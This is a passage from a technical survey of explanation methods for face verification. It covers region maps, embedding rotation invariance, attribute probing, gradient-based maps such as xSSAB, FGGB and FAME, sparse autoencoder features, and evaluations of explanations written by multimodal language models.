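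The difference can affect a decision. Suppose another enrolled person has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. With the whole face visible, the probe scores 0.42 against this person in both networks, so both reject the pair. If a scarf hides the mouth, the score stays at 0.42 in network A but rises to 0.85 in network B, which wrongly accepts the pair. The map for the original pair does not show this increase, but a second map, made against the other person's photograph, would.

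### Properties and joint effects

Adding up the dimensions hides which directions of the embedding matched. A region's score also combines the effects of everything the network extracted from that region. Hiding the mouth removes lip shape, skin texture and the wrinkles that suggest age together. If the shape adds 0.25 to the score and the apparent age subtracts 0.05, the map shows 0.20 for the mouth. Smaller superpixels would not separate the two effects, because the wrinkles and the lip outline share many pixels. An analyst would have to change one property at a time, for instance by using an editing program to age the mouth without changing its shape.

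The third thing that disappears is how regions acted together. Within one photograph, Shapley values divide a joint effect among the regions, as in the earlier example where 0.3 of the score appeared only when the whole face was visible. A comparison also involves joint effects between the two photographs. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) shows this for the simplest case, where the network multiplies its input x by a matrix W. The dot product of the two embeddings is then

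Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ x′ⱼ (WᵀW)ᵢⱼ

and every term belongs to a pair, one feature from each input. A map of the probe adds up all the pairs that include a given region. It shows 0.3 for the probe's eyes whether they resembled the eyes in the gallery image or its eyebrows.

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that methods that score features one at a time are not enough to explain similarity models. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) makes the same objection and includes Shapley values among these methods. The objection holds when the question is which parts of two images matched. Single-region scores are still useful when an examiner only wants to know what would happen if part of the probe were covered while the gallery image stayed the same.

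*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) scores every pair of words between two texts. It measures how each text's embedding responds to each of its words, multiplies the responses for each pair, and adds the products over the embedding's dimensions. In one example with a similarity of 0.82, the method's error was about 0.001. The work on CLIP, a network that compares captions with images, extends the method to phrases and image regions. For faces, the scores would show which regions matched each other, but each score would still be a sum over the embedding's dimensions. The method also requires the network's gradients.

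### Running the explainer on every dimension

An analyst with access to the embedding can use LIME or SHAP to explain each coordinate instead of the total score, as Doh and colleagues did when they calculated 512 Shapley values for every facial part. This requires no extra passes through the network, because each masked image already produces all 512 coordinates. Multiplying the resulting values by the gallery embedding's coordinates gives the complete table of contributions. The loss of direction therefore comes from choosing a single number to explain, not from hiding parts of the image.

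However, the columns of this table may have no meaning. Suppose someone rotates every embedding in the system by the same rotation R. The score of any pair stays the same, since

(Rg) · (Rp) = g · p

and so does every decision and every ranking. The coordinates all change. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees in the first two dimensions moves the gallery embedding to (1, 0, 0). The probe can then contribute to the score only through dimension 1, and the table becomes:

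| Contribution after rotation | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Region total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, either network | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mouth, either network | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Rotation has made the two networks' tables identical. This works for any pair of photographs, because some rotation always places the gallery embedding on a single axis. The 512-column table then contains the ordinary region map and 511 columns of zeros. The apparent extra detail about the comparison depended on the choice of axes.

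After the rotation, networks A and B still differ in where the masked faces lie relative to other embeddings. With the mouth hidden, the probe's similarity to its intact version is 0.90 in network A and only 0.43 in network B, and no rotation changes these figures. Hiding the mouth therefore moved the embedding much further in network B than in network A, although similarity to the original can't explain why a pair matched.

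Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their importance scores do not change when the embedding space is rotated, and they regard this as a reason to explain dot products. The proof also applies to a matching score, where the second vector comes from the gallery image. Because of this invariance, a region map does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, but it also cannot show the role of individual dimensions.

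ArcFace's training loss has no preferred axes either, because it depends only on the angles between embeddings and weight vectors, and rotating both together leaves those angles unchanged. Other parts of training, such as normalising each coordinate separately, may favour certain axes, but this would not give those axes a meaning a person could name.

Experiments suggest that separately trained networks differ largely by a rotation. In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested ten face verification networks. At a false accept rate of 0.01, the average true accept rate was 0.96 when the same network embedded both images. When two different networks embedded them, the rate was 0.91 with a rotation aligning the embeddings and 0.95 with an unrestricted linear map.

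In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) compared ArcFace embeddings with those of AdaFace, another face recognition network. They subtracted each network's average embedding, learned a rotation (possibly with a reflection) from 70 per cent of the people, and tested it on the rest.

| ArcFace compared with AdaFace | Before rotation | After rotation |
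|---|---|---|
| Right person ranked first, LFW | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Right person ranked first, frontal photographs from CFP | 0.6% | 98.5% |
| Genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1%, LFW | 0.8% | 96.7% |
| Genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1%, CFP | 1.2% | 68.4% |

Before the rotation, comparing the two sets of coordinates was no better than guessing. So an analyst who found that dimension 17 of ArcFace mattered for a match would have no reason to expect dimension 17 of AdaFace to matter too. In the last row, almost a third of genuine pairs failed even with frontal photographs, so the two networks' embeddings are not exact rotations of each other.

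### Whether a direction has a meaning

A direction becomes useful for explanation once someone has tested what it represents. Suppose experiments have shown that a direction u, a vector of length one, tracks whether a person wears glasses. The matching score then splits into two parts:

s = (u · g)(u · p) + the contribution of all directions at right angles to u

If u · g is 0.5 and u · p is 0.4, glasses account for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the score. Running LIME on u · p shows which regions of the probe produce that contribution. Rotating the embedding space no longer matters, because u rotates with the embeddings. The explanation depends entirely on the experiments showing that u represents glasses, since a map alone cannot show this.

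Crabbé and van der Schaar studied disentangled autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct images while their training encourages each coordinate to represent a separate property, such as position or size. They trained 120 on handwritten digits and 120 on simple shapes, then mapped which parts of an image each coordinate depended on. The maps were hard to interpret, even for the networks whose maps overlapped least. One coordinate responded to an image but not to a very similar one, and several coordinates often depended on the same part of the picture.

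Training that pushed harder for separate properties did not reliably separate the maps. As the push got stronger, the maps became slightly less correlated with each other for digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and more correlated for shapes (0.43). The researchers explain that a network can read both the position and the size of a shape from its edges, so two coordinates with different meanings can have similar maps. On a face, the width of the nose and the direction the head faces might both depend on the outline of the nose.

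They conclude that combining the maps loses no interpretable information specific to each coordinate. This is fair for what a viewer can read from the maps, at least in these small networks. But position and size are different properties even when their maps look alike, and telling them apart requires changing one property at a time and observing how the coordinates respond.

### What region maps do well

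For many practical questions, an examiner doesn't need to know the direction in which the embedding changed. Suppose a watermark crosses the cheek in a passport photograph, and the pair scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5. If removing the watermark lowers the score to 0.41, the acceptance depended on the watermark, whichever embedding dimensions were affected. The same test can show that a matcher relied on the background or that a scarf caused a rejection. Masking measures how sensitive the score is to each region, in the same units as the threshold.

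Region maps also don't require access to the embedding, so an examiner can make them for two commercial products with different architectures and embedding lengths, and compare the results region by region. A judge, an engineer and the person in the photograph all understand the regions in the same way, but none of them could interpret an embedding coordinate without further experiments.

More comparisons can reveal some of the missing geometry from scores alone. Comparing the same masked probe with several gallery photographs shows how its embedding moves relative to each of them, as in the example of the wrongly accepted person.

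Region maps are therefore incomplete explanations of a comparison, but they can still be correct. Doubts about the mask itself aside, masking can establish that covering the eyes would lower the score by 0.16, but concluding that the system matched the shape of the eyes requires a different kind of evidence.

### A matcher that adds up patches

RRFNet, the patch-based matcher from *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, has the regional account built into its score. It calculates a vector of 512 numbers for each patch separately, and the embedding of the face is the average of these vectors. If fᵢ and hⱼ are the patch vectors of the two photographs, F and H are their sums, and the similarity is

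s = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ · hⱼ / (‖F‖ ‖H‖)

Each photograph has 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so the sum has 1,089 terms, one for every pair of patches. The terms add up exactly to the score and show which part of one face matched which part of the other.

This exactness causes little or no loss of benchmark accuracy. The table gives percentages for matchers trained on WebFace4M, a large dataset, with a ResNet100 network. The Hadrian dataset has large differences in facial hair.

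| Matcher | LFW | CPLFW | Hadrian | Average over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.82 | 94.50 | 93.70 | 95.09 |
| AdaFace | 99.80 | 94.63 | 94.82 | 95.28 |
| RRFNet, 28-pixel patches | 99.77 | 94.57 | 94.47 | 95.07 |
| RRFNet, 56-pixel patches | 99.75 | 94.98 | 95.80 | 95.46 |

An earlier version with 28-pixel patches compared only patches at the same position and averaged 93.12. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from allowing any patch to match any other. Most of these differences are too small to rank the matchers, and benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to errors at a false match rate of one in a million. RRFNet takes 49 or 81 hours to train, compared with 17 for ArcFace, and takes about two to three times as long to compare a pair.

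Even here, an exact contribution differs from the effect of removing a patch, because all patches share the denominator. Suppose the gallery embedding points in the direction (1, 0), and the probe has two patches with vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score is 0.6. The first patch contributes 0.6 and the second contributes zero. But removing the second patch leaves (3, 0) and raises the score to 1, because that patch made the vector longer without adding to the numerator.

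In deletion and insertion tests on LFW, RRFNet's 28-pixel maps scored 0.199 and 0.822, compared with 0.282 and 0.787 for xFace's maps of ArcFace. The two sets of scores come from different matchers as well as different maps. A random map scored 0.658 in both tests with ArcFace, but the published comparison has no random map for RRFNet, so it is unclear how much of RRFNet's advantage comes from its maps.

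RRFNet recovers the joint effects between patches, but the other two losses remain on a smaller scale because each term in its sum is also a dot product of two 512-dimensional vectors. A high similarity between two mouth patches, for example, may come from the lips, the skin texture or a moustache.

### Whether similar behaviour fixes the explanation

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using a public network to explain the decision of a commercial matcher with similar accuracy, as an examiner who cannot query the matcher might do. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not test face matching. They studied models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images of many kinds.

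Six pretrained networks were left unchanged, and a small prediction module was attached to each and trained ten times with different random seeds. The two best models, based on Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the human ratings. Disagreement among the raters limited the achievable correlation to about 0.82.

LIME maps from repeated training of the same network were similar, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. Maps from different networks agreed only weakly. With an occlusion method that used patches of three sizes, correlations between networks were near zero on average, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. Those two also appeared to predict authenticity mainly from image quality. After the researchers removed the influence of quality ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was at most 0.03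 for the VGG networks and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the others.

Part of the disagreement may come from the explanation methods. LIME's surrogates had an average R² of only about 0.44 to 0.60, and the researchers advise interpreting those maps cautiously. The high agreement within each network is also less impressive than it looks, because only the small module changed between runs. But the VGG result doesn't depend on any map, and shows that models with comparable accuracy can rely on different information.

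The models in this study behaved similarly, but not identically. If two matchers gave the same score to every pair of images, including masked ones, LIME and SHAP would produce the same maps for both, because they use only the scores. Agreement on ordinary photographs is a much weaker condition, and Rubab and colleagues aligned their networks on intact faces. Two networks that agree on those may still score a face differently when a black patch covers the nose. A map from a public network is therefore poor evidence about a commercial one unless their scores also agree on the masked images. Even if all those scores matched, the coordinates of the commercial embedding would remain unknown.

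## Experiments on the embedding itself

Researchers with access to the embeddings can test which properties of a face the embeddings contain, such as age or glasses. They can also trace a matching score back through the embedding's dimensions to the pixels. The tests for properties come closest to showing what region maps leave out, but most of them examine one photograph at a time rather than a comparison.

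### Predicting attributes from the embedding

A researcher can test whether embeddings contain information about glasses by fitting a linear classifier to the embeddings of many photographs labelled "glasses" or "no glasses". The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts glasses if the total is high enough. Its weights define a direction in the embedding space. If the classifier is also accurate for people it wasn't fitted on, the embeddings contain information about glasses, even though the matcher was trained only to tell people apart.

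In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) used a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between the embedding vector and an attribute, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the attribute. They examined two face recognition networks, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet-v2. The final layer had more information about age than about sex, and the least about yaw, the angle by which the head turns to the side. All three amounts fell during training, as one would expect if training removes what does not help to identify people.

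Mutual information has a different maximum for each attribute, which can affect their order. It can't exceed one bit for an attribute with two values, but it can for age in years, so age may come first without being the easiest to predict accurately.

In *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict 47 attributes from the embeddings of two networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. They used the VGGFace2 dataset, whose training and test photographs show different people, and took the attribute labels from an automatically annotated collection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for some of the attributes. The AUC is the chance that a random photograph with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

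| Attribute | AdaFace | SwinFace |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Brown eyes | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Smiling | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Moustache | 0.91 | 0.99 |

SwinFace's near-perfect results are unsurprising, because its developers also trained it to estimate age, expression and other attributes. AdaFace was trained only for recognition, so it is the better test of how much attribute information remains after such training. Manojlovska and colleagues conclude that AdaFace's training removes much of this information.

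Errors in the labels can't explain AdaFace's lower results, since the same labels gave almost perfect results for SwinFace. But these classifiers added only a linear layer to the frozen network, and a more flexible one might have recovered more information from AdaFace.

### Why recoverable information may not matter to a match

A classifier can recover an attribute perfectly even if the attribute hardly affects any matching score. Suppose an embedding of length one has a component of +0.05 along some direction when a person wears glasses and −0.05 when they don't. A classifier can always detect the glasses from the sign of this component. The direction contributes the product of the two photographs' components to the score, which is +0.0025 if both or neither show glasses and −0.0025 otherwise. Glasses can therefore change the score by only 0.005 through this direction, which would matter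 only for a pair very close to the threshold.

A classifier may also rely on a related attribute. With AdaFace, the AUC was 0.76 for lipstick and 0.75 for being female. The lipstick classifier could have reached a similar result by detecting women instead of lipstick.

To show that an attribute affects a match, an experimenter has to intervene. One intervention changes the vector. If u is the direction that tracks glasses, with length one, the experimenter removes it from an embedding e by calculating

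e′ = e − (u · e)u

and then rescales the result to length one. In the earlier example, the gallery embedding had a component of 0.5 along u and the probe had 0.4, so this direction contributed 0.2 to the score. If the pair scores 0.62, removing u from both embeddings leaves 0.42 before rescaling and 0.53 after. With a threshold of 0.55, the matcher would no longer accept the pair.

This calculation shows how much the direction matters, but not that it represents only glasses. To test that, the experimenter needs photographs of the same people with and without glasses, taken under the same conditions. If putting on glasses moves the embedding mainly along u, the interpretation is sound. If the embedding also moves far in other directions, glasses affect the score in ways that removing u does not capture. If the component along u varies widely among people without glasses, removing it also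 removes other information.

### Tracing the score through each dimension

Gradient methods can show which pixels affect each dimension of the embedding, but not what that dimension represents. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes as each pixel changes, and software can calculate it for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network.

In *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) present a method called xSSAB, which first multiplies the corresponding coordinates of the two embeddings. When both embeddings have length one, these products add up to the matching score. With N dimensions and a threshold t, a dimension whose product is at least t/N counts as an argument for a match, and any other dimension counts as an argument against it. The cutoff is t/N because the pair would just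 reach the threshold if every dimension contributed that amount.

In the two-dimensional example from the start, Anna's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the rejected probe is (0.92, −0.38). Multiplying them dimension by dimension gives 0.55 and −0.31. The threshold of 0.5, split evenly, is 0.25 per dimension, so the first dimension supports the match and the second opposes it. xSSAB calculates one gradient map from the supporting dimensions and another from the opposing ones. It then takes absolute values, subtracts the second map from the first and blurs the result.

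The split depends on the choice of axes. If a rotation puts Anna's embedding on the first axis, the products become 0.246 and 0, and both dimensions now oppose the match, although the score is the same. LIME and SHAP maps of the score do not depend on the choice of axes.

To test xSSAB, Huber and colleagues pasted 27 patches of 16 by 16 pixels into one photograph of each pair in LFW. The patches came from a different person in genuine pairs, and made the two photographs more alike in pairs of different people. They raised ArcFace's error rate from 0.5 per cent on the original pairs to 66 per cent for false matches and 61 per cent for false non-matches. The researchers then restored the original pixels in the order given by each map, 5 per cent at a time. A good map ranks the pasted patches highly, so the errors fall quickly and the area under the error curve is small.

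| Method, on ArcFace | Area, false matches | Area, false non-matches | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| xFace, first variant | 4.61 | 7.25 | 12.49 |
| xSSAB | 8.34 | 12.64 | 0.24 |
| Random order | 12.96 | 17.01 | not reported |

xSSAB beat the random order on all four networks tested, but xFace, which needs only the scores, did better still. Access to the embedding made the explanation about 50 times faster, not more accurate.

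### FGGB

FGGB, by Lu and colleagues, calculates a separate gradient map for every dimension. They were concerned that raw gradients fluctuate and may vanish even for a dimension that matters a great deal to the score. For photograph A, the map of dimension k is

Gₖ = ∂Aₖ / ∂(pixels of A)

where Aₖ is the kth coordinate of A's embedding. FGGB takes the absolute values and divides the map by its overall length, so that every dimension's map has the same length. It then adds up the maps with weights that depend on both photographs:

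S = Σₖ (|Gₖ| / ‖Gₖ‖) × (wₖ − t/N), with wₖ = AₖBₖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Positive values of S form the similarity map and negative values form the dissimilarity map.

The products wₖ add up to the matching score s, so the weights in the formula add up to s − t, the pair's margin over the threshold. This total is positive for accepted pairs and negative for rejected ones, which connects the map to the decision. A map of the score alone lacks this connection.

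For the rejected probe above, the two weights are 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 and −0.31 − 0.25 = −0.56. Suppose the photograph has only two pixels, and the gradients are (0.3, −0.4) for the first dimension and (0.04, 0.03) for the second. After taking absolute values and dividing by the lengths, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The map is

0.30 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.56 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.27, −0.10)

so FGGB marks both pixels as dissimilar. The raw gradients of the second dimension were only a tenth as large as those of the first, but dividing by the length removed this difference. This protects important dimensions with weak gradients, but it also means that the map no longer shows how strongly the pixels affect the score.

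FGGB scored well in the masking tests described earlier, particularly for rejected pairs. Lu and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it also worked on AdaFace and MobileFaceNet. However, it needs gradients from inside the network, so it cannot work on a product that returns only scores.

FGGB and xSSAB both use the individual dimensions of the embedding and then add them up. The final map still shows only where the evidence lies, not which property of the face the network encoded there. Publishing FGGB's separate maps wouldn't solve this, because the individual dimensions have no guaranteed meaning.

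### Changing the image step by step

Zhang and Günther adapted FAME from LOTS, a method Günther and others had developed to attack neural networks. FAME makes many small changes to the photograph, each in the direction that most reduces a chosen quantity, which for a similarity map is the matching score. In each of 500 steps, the pixel with the largest gradient changes by 1/255, and the others change in proportion to their gradients. The map is the absolute difference between the final and original photographs, blurred and rescaled.

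FAME's maps therefore show where small, coordinated changes would lower the score most. These changes don't have to resemble real changes to a face, such as wearing a scarf or growing a beard.

**Testing class activation maps.** Zhang and Günther used FAME to find that Grad-CAM's enlarged maps can mark the wrong region, as noted earlier. They changed the image to push the activity of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid inside the network towards zero, then looked at which pixels had changed. In a 112 by 112 pixel crop, each cell lines up with a 16 by 16 pixel square.

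The changes stayed in fairly fixed local areas for IResNet34, but not for IResNet50 and IResNet101. The published evidence for face networks consists of images based on one profile face, with no measurement over many photographs, so it is unclear how far the areas typically shift. Still, it shows that a cell need not depend mainly on the pixels beneath it.

The result is not evidence against LIME, SHAP or CorrRISE, because these methods don't need to match cells inside the network to places on the face. The result also doesn't show what the cells represent.

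**Results on faces.** Zhang and Günther ran deletion and insertion tests on IResNet18, IResNet50 and IResNet101, all trained with AdaFace. The photographs came from AR Face, from CFP, which has frontal and profile views, and from SCface, which has surveillance images taken at three distances. They altered the probe but not the gallery image, so that the two photographs would not have matching black areas. The table gives some of the results for IResNet101 in per cent.

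| Method | Deletion, sunglasses | Insertion, sunglasses | Deletion, frontal pairs | Insertion, frontal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.62 | 77.89 | 86.41 | 91.94 |
| Grad-CAM, element-wise | 60.44 | 90.09 | 70.17 | 96.70 |
| CorrRISE | 58.39 | 91.24 | 86.46 | 96.81 |
| FGGB | 58.09 | 83.71 | 69.10 | 91.39 |
| FAME | 56.12 | 92.07 | 65.70 | 96.71 |

FAME was best or close to best in most tests, though its lead was often small. For example, in comparisons of frontal photographs with profiles, its deletion score was 55.82 and CorrRISE's was 56.31. On AR Face photographs without coverings, all methods scored between 50 and 55 in both tests on all three networks, so these tests could hardly distinguish them.

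Grad-CAM's poor results come only partly from enlarging the grid. It also averages its weights over all positions, which suits networks that later average over positions, but face networks usually keep the positions separate. The element-wise version still enlarges the grid but doesn't average the weights. For photographs with sunglasses, it closed about three quarters of the gap in deletion scores between Grad-CAM and FAME.

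FAME was also faster than some competing methods, taking 2,116 seconds for 700 pairs, compared with 7,426 for CorrRISE and 9,559 for FGGB. Zhang and Günther had to reimplement FGGB because they found no official code.

**Similar and dissimilar regions.** FAME lowers the score to make a similarity map and raises it to make a dissimilarity map. The two gradients differ only in sign, so the first step changes each pixel by the same amount in opposite directions. FAME keeps only the size of the changes, so the maps are identical after one step and can differ only after later steps. On AR Face, the similarity map concentrated on the eyes and forehead, and the dissimilarity map on a mouth covered by a scarf. On CFP, both concentrated on areas such as the bridge of the nose and the outline of the cheek. When the maps overlap like this, a reader can't take one as evidence for the match and the other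 as evidence against it.

### Describing an embedding in words

Manojlovska and colleagues trained their attribute classifiers mainly as a reference for another method, CLIP-SMU, which describes an embedding in words. It uses CLIP's text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector. The researchers kept the face network fixed and trained the text encoder so that the vector for a description such as "young, smiling, eyeglasses" lies close to the embedding of a matching face. CLIP-SMU then compares a new embedding with the vector for each attribute and lists the attributes with high cosine similarity.

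This is again a linear classifier, because the similarity is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, but the weights come from the text encoder. The descriptions performed much worse than the ordinary classifiers. Across 20 attributes, CLIP-SMU's AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 for AdaFace and from 0.59 to 0.92 for SwinFace.

For AdaFace, the AUC for "female" was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the ordinary classifier reached 0.75 on embeddings from the same network. The embeddings therefore contained information that the text encoder failed to describe, so a description that omits an attribute is not good evidence that the embedding lacks it. The opposite error also occurred, particularly with an unmodified version of CLIP, which listed many attributes that the faces did not have. One published description includes both "Bald" and "Brown Hair".

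Even a perfect description of an embedding would cover only one photograph. The embeddings of two photographs might both fit "eyeglasses", but this would not show how much glasses contributed to their matching score.

### Sparse autoencoders in FaceMINT

Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, in *FaceMINT*, look for meaningful directions without choosing the attributes in advance. They cite *Beyond Identity*, an earlier study by Terhörst and others, for the observation that single coordinates mix several properties of a face. A network may store more properties than it has dimensions by giving each a direction that overlaps with others. FaceMINT, a software library, includes sparse autoencoders, which try to separate these directions by rewriting an embedding x as

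x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₆₅₅₃₆d₆₅₅₃₆

plus, in most versions, a constant vector. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction learned from many embeddings, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active for this photograph. Training keeps most of the f values at zero, in the hope that each direction will then stand for one recognisable property. As with the direction for glasses, the choice of axes doesn't matter.

Rot and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on AdaFace and SwinFace embeddings, using the large Glint360K dataset. The autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings almost perfectly, with an average of 200 to 301 active features for SwinFace and 342 to 941 for AdaFace. The highest average is a small share of the 65,536 available features, but it exceeds the 512 numbers in the embedding. Since any 512 independent directions can reproduce such a vector exactly, good reconstruction is not evidence that the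 features are meaningful.

To interpret the features, the researchers sampled 200 features active for hundreds to thousands of photographs from each autoencoder. For each feature, two examiners looked at up to 256 photographs that activated it most strongly, and accepted an interpretation only if they agreed on it. The researchers give 16 examples, including infants, baseball caps, older men with beards, and caricatures, but report that relatively few features had an apparent meaning.

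They then asked 89 people to describe what the photographs for 11 of these features had in common. Almost everyone recognised caricatures (99 per cent), infants (98 per cent) and covered mouths (96 per cent). Only 25 per cent mentioned squinting, 19 per cent red cheeks and 17 per cent a large forehead, so these three labels are doubtful.

A label can also hide the influence of individual people. The 256 photographs that most strongly activated the feature for a bindi, a mark worn on the forehead, show only 41 people, and one person appears in 92 of the photographs. The feature may respond partly to that person's face.

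FaceMINT appears to contradict the work on CLIP-SMU, although the two studies share two researchers. AdaFace was the harder network to describe in words, but its features were easier to interpret. Both findings can be true because an attribute classifier has to sort every photograph correctly, whereas a feature can look convincing if its strongest examples fit the label. Of the 256 photographs that most activated the feature for young Asian men, another program classified 250 as Asian, but this doesn't show how many other Asian faces the feature missed.

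### Testing whether the features matter

Rot and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the property that a feature seemed to represent. For "bald white men", they added hair. They used 62 photographs for the bindi feature and 16 for each of the other features. The last column compares the embedding of each original with that of its edited copy.

| Feature | Activation before | Activation after | Cosine similarity, original and edited |
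|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The activations fell sharply in every case, which is good evidence that the features respond to these properties or to something closely tied to them. The edited faces' similarity scores with the originals stayed well above the matchers' thresholds of 0.25 and 0.2 on average, so the networks still generally recognised them as the same people.

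The researchers also conclude that the edits switched off only the intended feature, because the number of active features typically fell by about one. But that number could fall by one even if other features had switched on or off or changed in strength. A cosine of 0.58 corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, a large change for removing a mark from the forehead. The bindi feature is unlikely to account for most of that change, because more than 900 features were active at once and its activation of 1.73 was slightly below the average of about 1.9 for active features in that autoencoder. The editing may have altered other parts of the face, or the bindi may affect many features.

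The experiment therefore connects the bindi to the feature, but not the feature to a match. An experimenter could test the second connection by setting the feature to zero, reconstructing the embedding and comparing it with a gallery embedding again. Nothing in the photograph would have to change. Ignoring the constant vector, the features also divide the dot product of two embeddings into

g · p ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(g) fⱼ(p) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

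so an analyst could calculate how much "beard" in one photograph and "beard" in the other add to the score. With 300 active features in each photograph there would be 90,000 terms, and most would involve features that nobody can name.

Rot and colleagues criticise SHAP-based explanations for working only on the input and failing to capture the embedding. This is fair with regard to what directions in the embedding mean. But a SHAP map of a matching score measures how hiding a region of the image affects a comparison, which their own experiments do not measure.

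### Explanations written by language models

Multimodal language models, which accept images and text, can write explanations that are much easier to read than a list of features. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) asked three of them to explain comparisons made by AdaFace, including borderline and difficult pairs. It reports that GPT-4o consistently pointed to meaningful cues, such as the shape of the eyebrows and jawline, and that Grok-4 also did well. Gemini did not produce meaningful explanations.

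GPT-4o corrected some of AdaFace's errors. These corrections are useful to an examiner who wants a second opinion, but they show that its text did not explain AdaFace's decision. GPT-4o based its answers on the photographs, without access to the directions in AdaFace's embedding that produced the score.

Textual explanations from multimodal large language models may not even describe the photographs correctly. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) tested them on IJB-S, a dataset with surveillance images and extreme poses. Even when the models correctly decided whether two images showed the same person, their explanations often cited facial attributes that the images did not support. Giving the models a conventional face recognition system's score and decision improved their decisions, but did not consistently make their explanations more faithful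 to the images.

Sony and colleagues also propose using a likelihood ratio to measure how strong an explanation is as evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the images show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people. Suppose a model's explanations include "a similar jawline" for 60 per cent of pairs of the same person and 50 per cent of pairs of different people. The ratio is 1.2, so the phrase is very weak evidence, however plausible it sounds.

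Many people have similar features, such as jawlines. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a pair of different people to whom all the tested models gave a high similarity score, and concludes that a correct account of shared features can still support a wrong identification.

An examiner could test a written explanation as a hypothesis about the matcher. If the explanation attributes a match to the jawline, the examiner can alter the jawline in one photograph and run the matcher again. If the score hardly changes, the jawline probably didn't produce the match, even if the two jawlines look alike.
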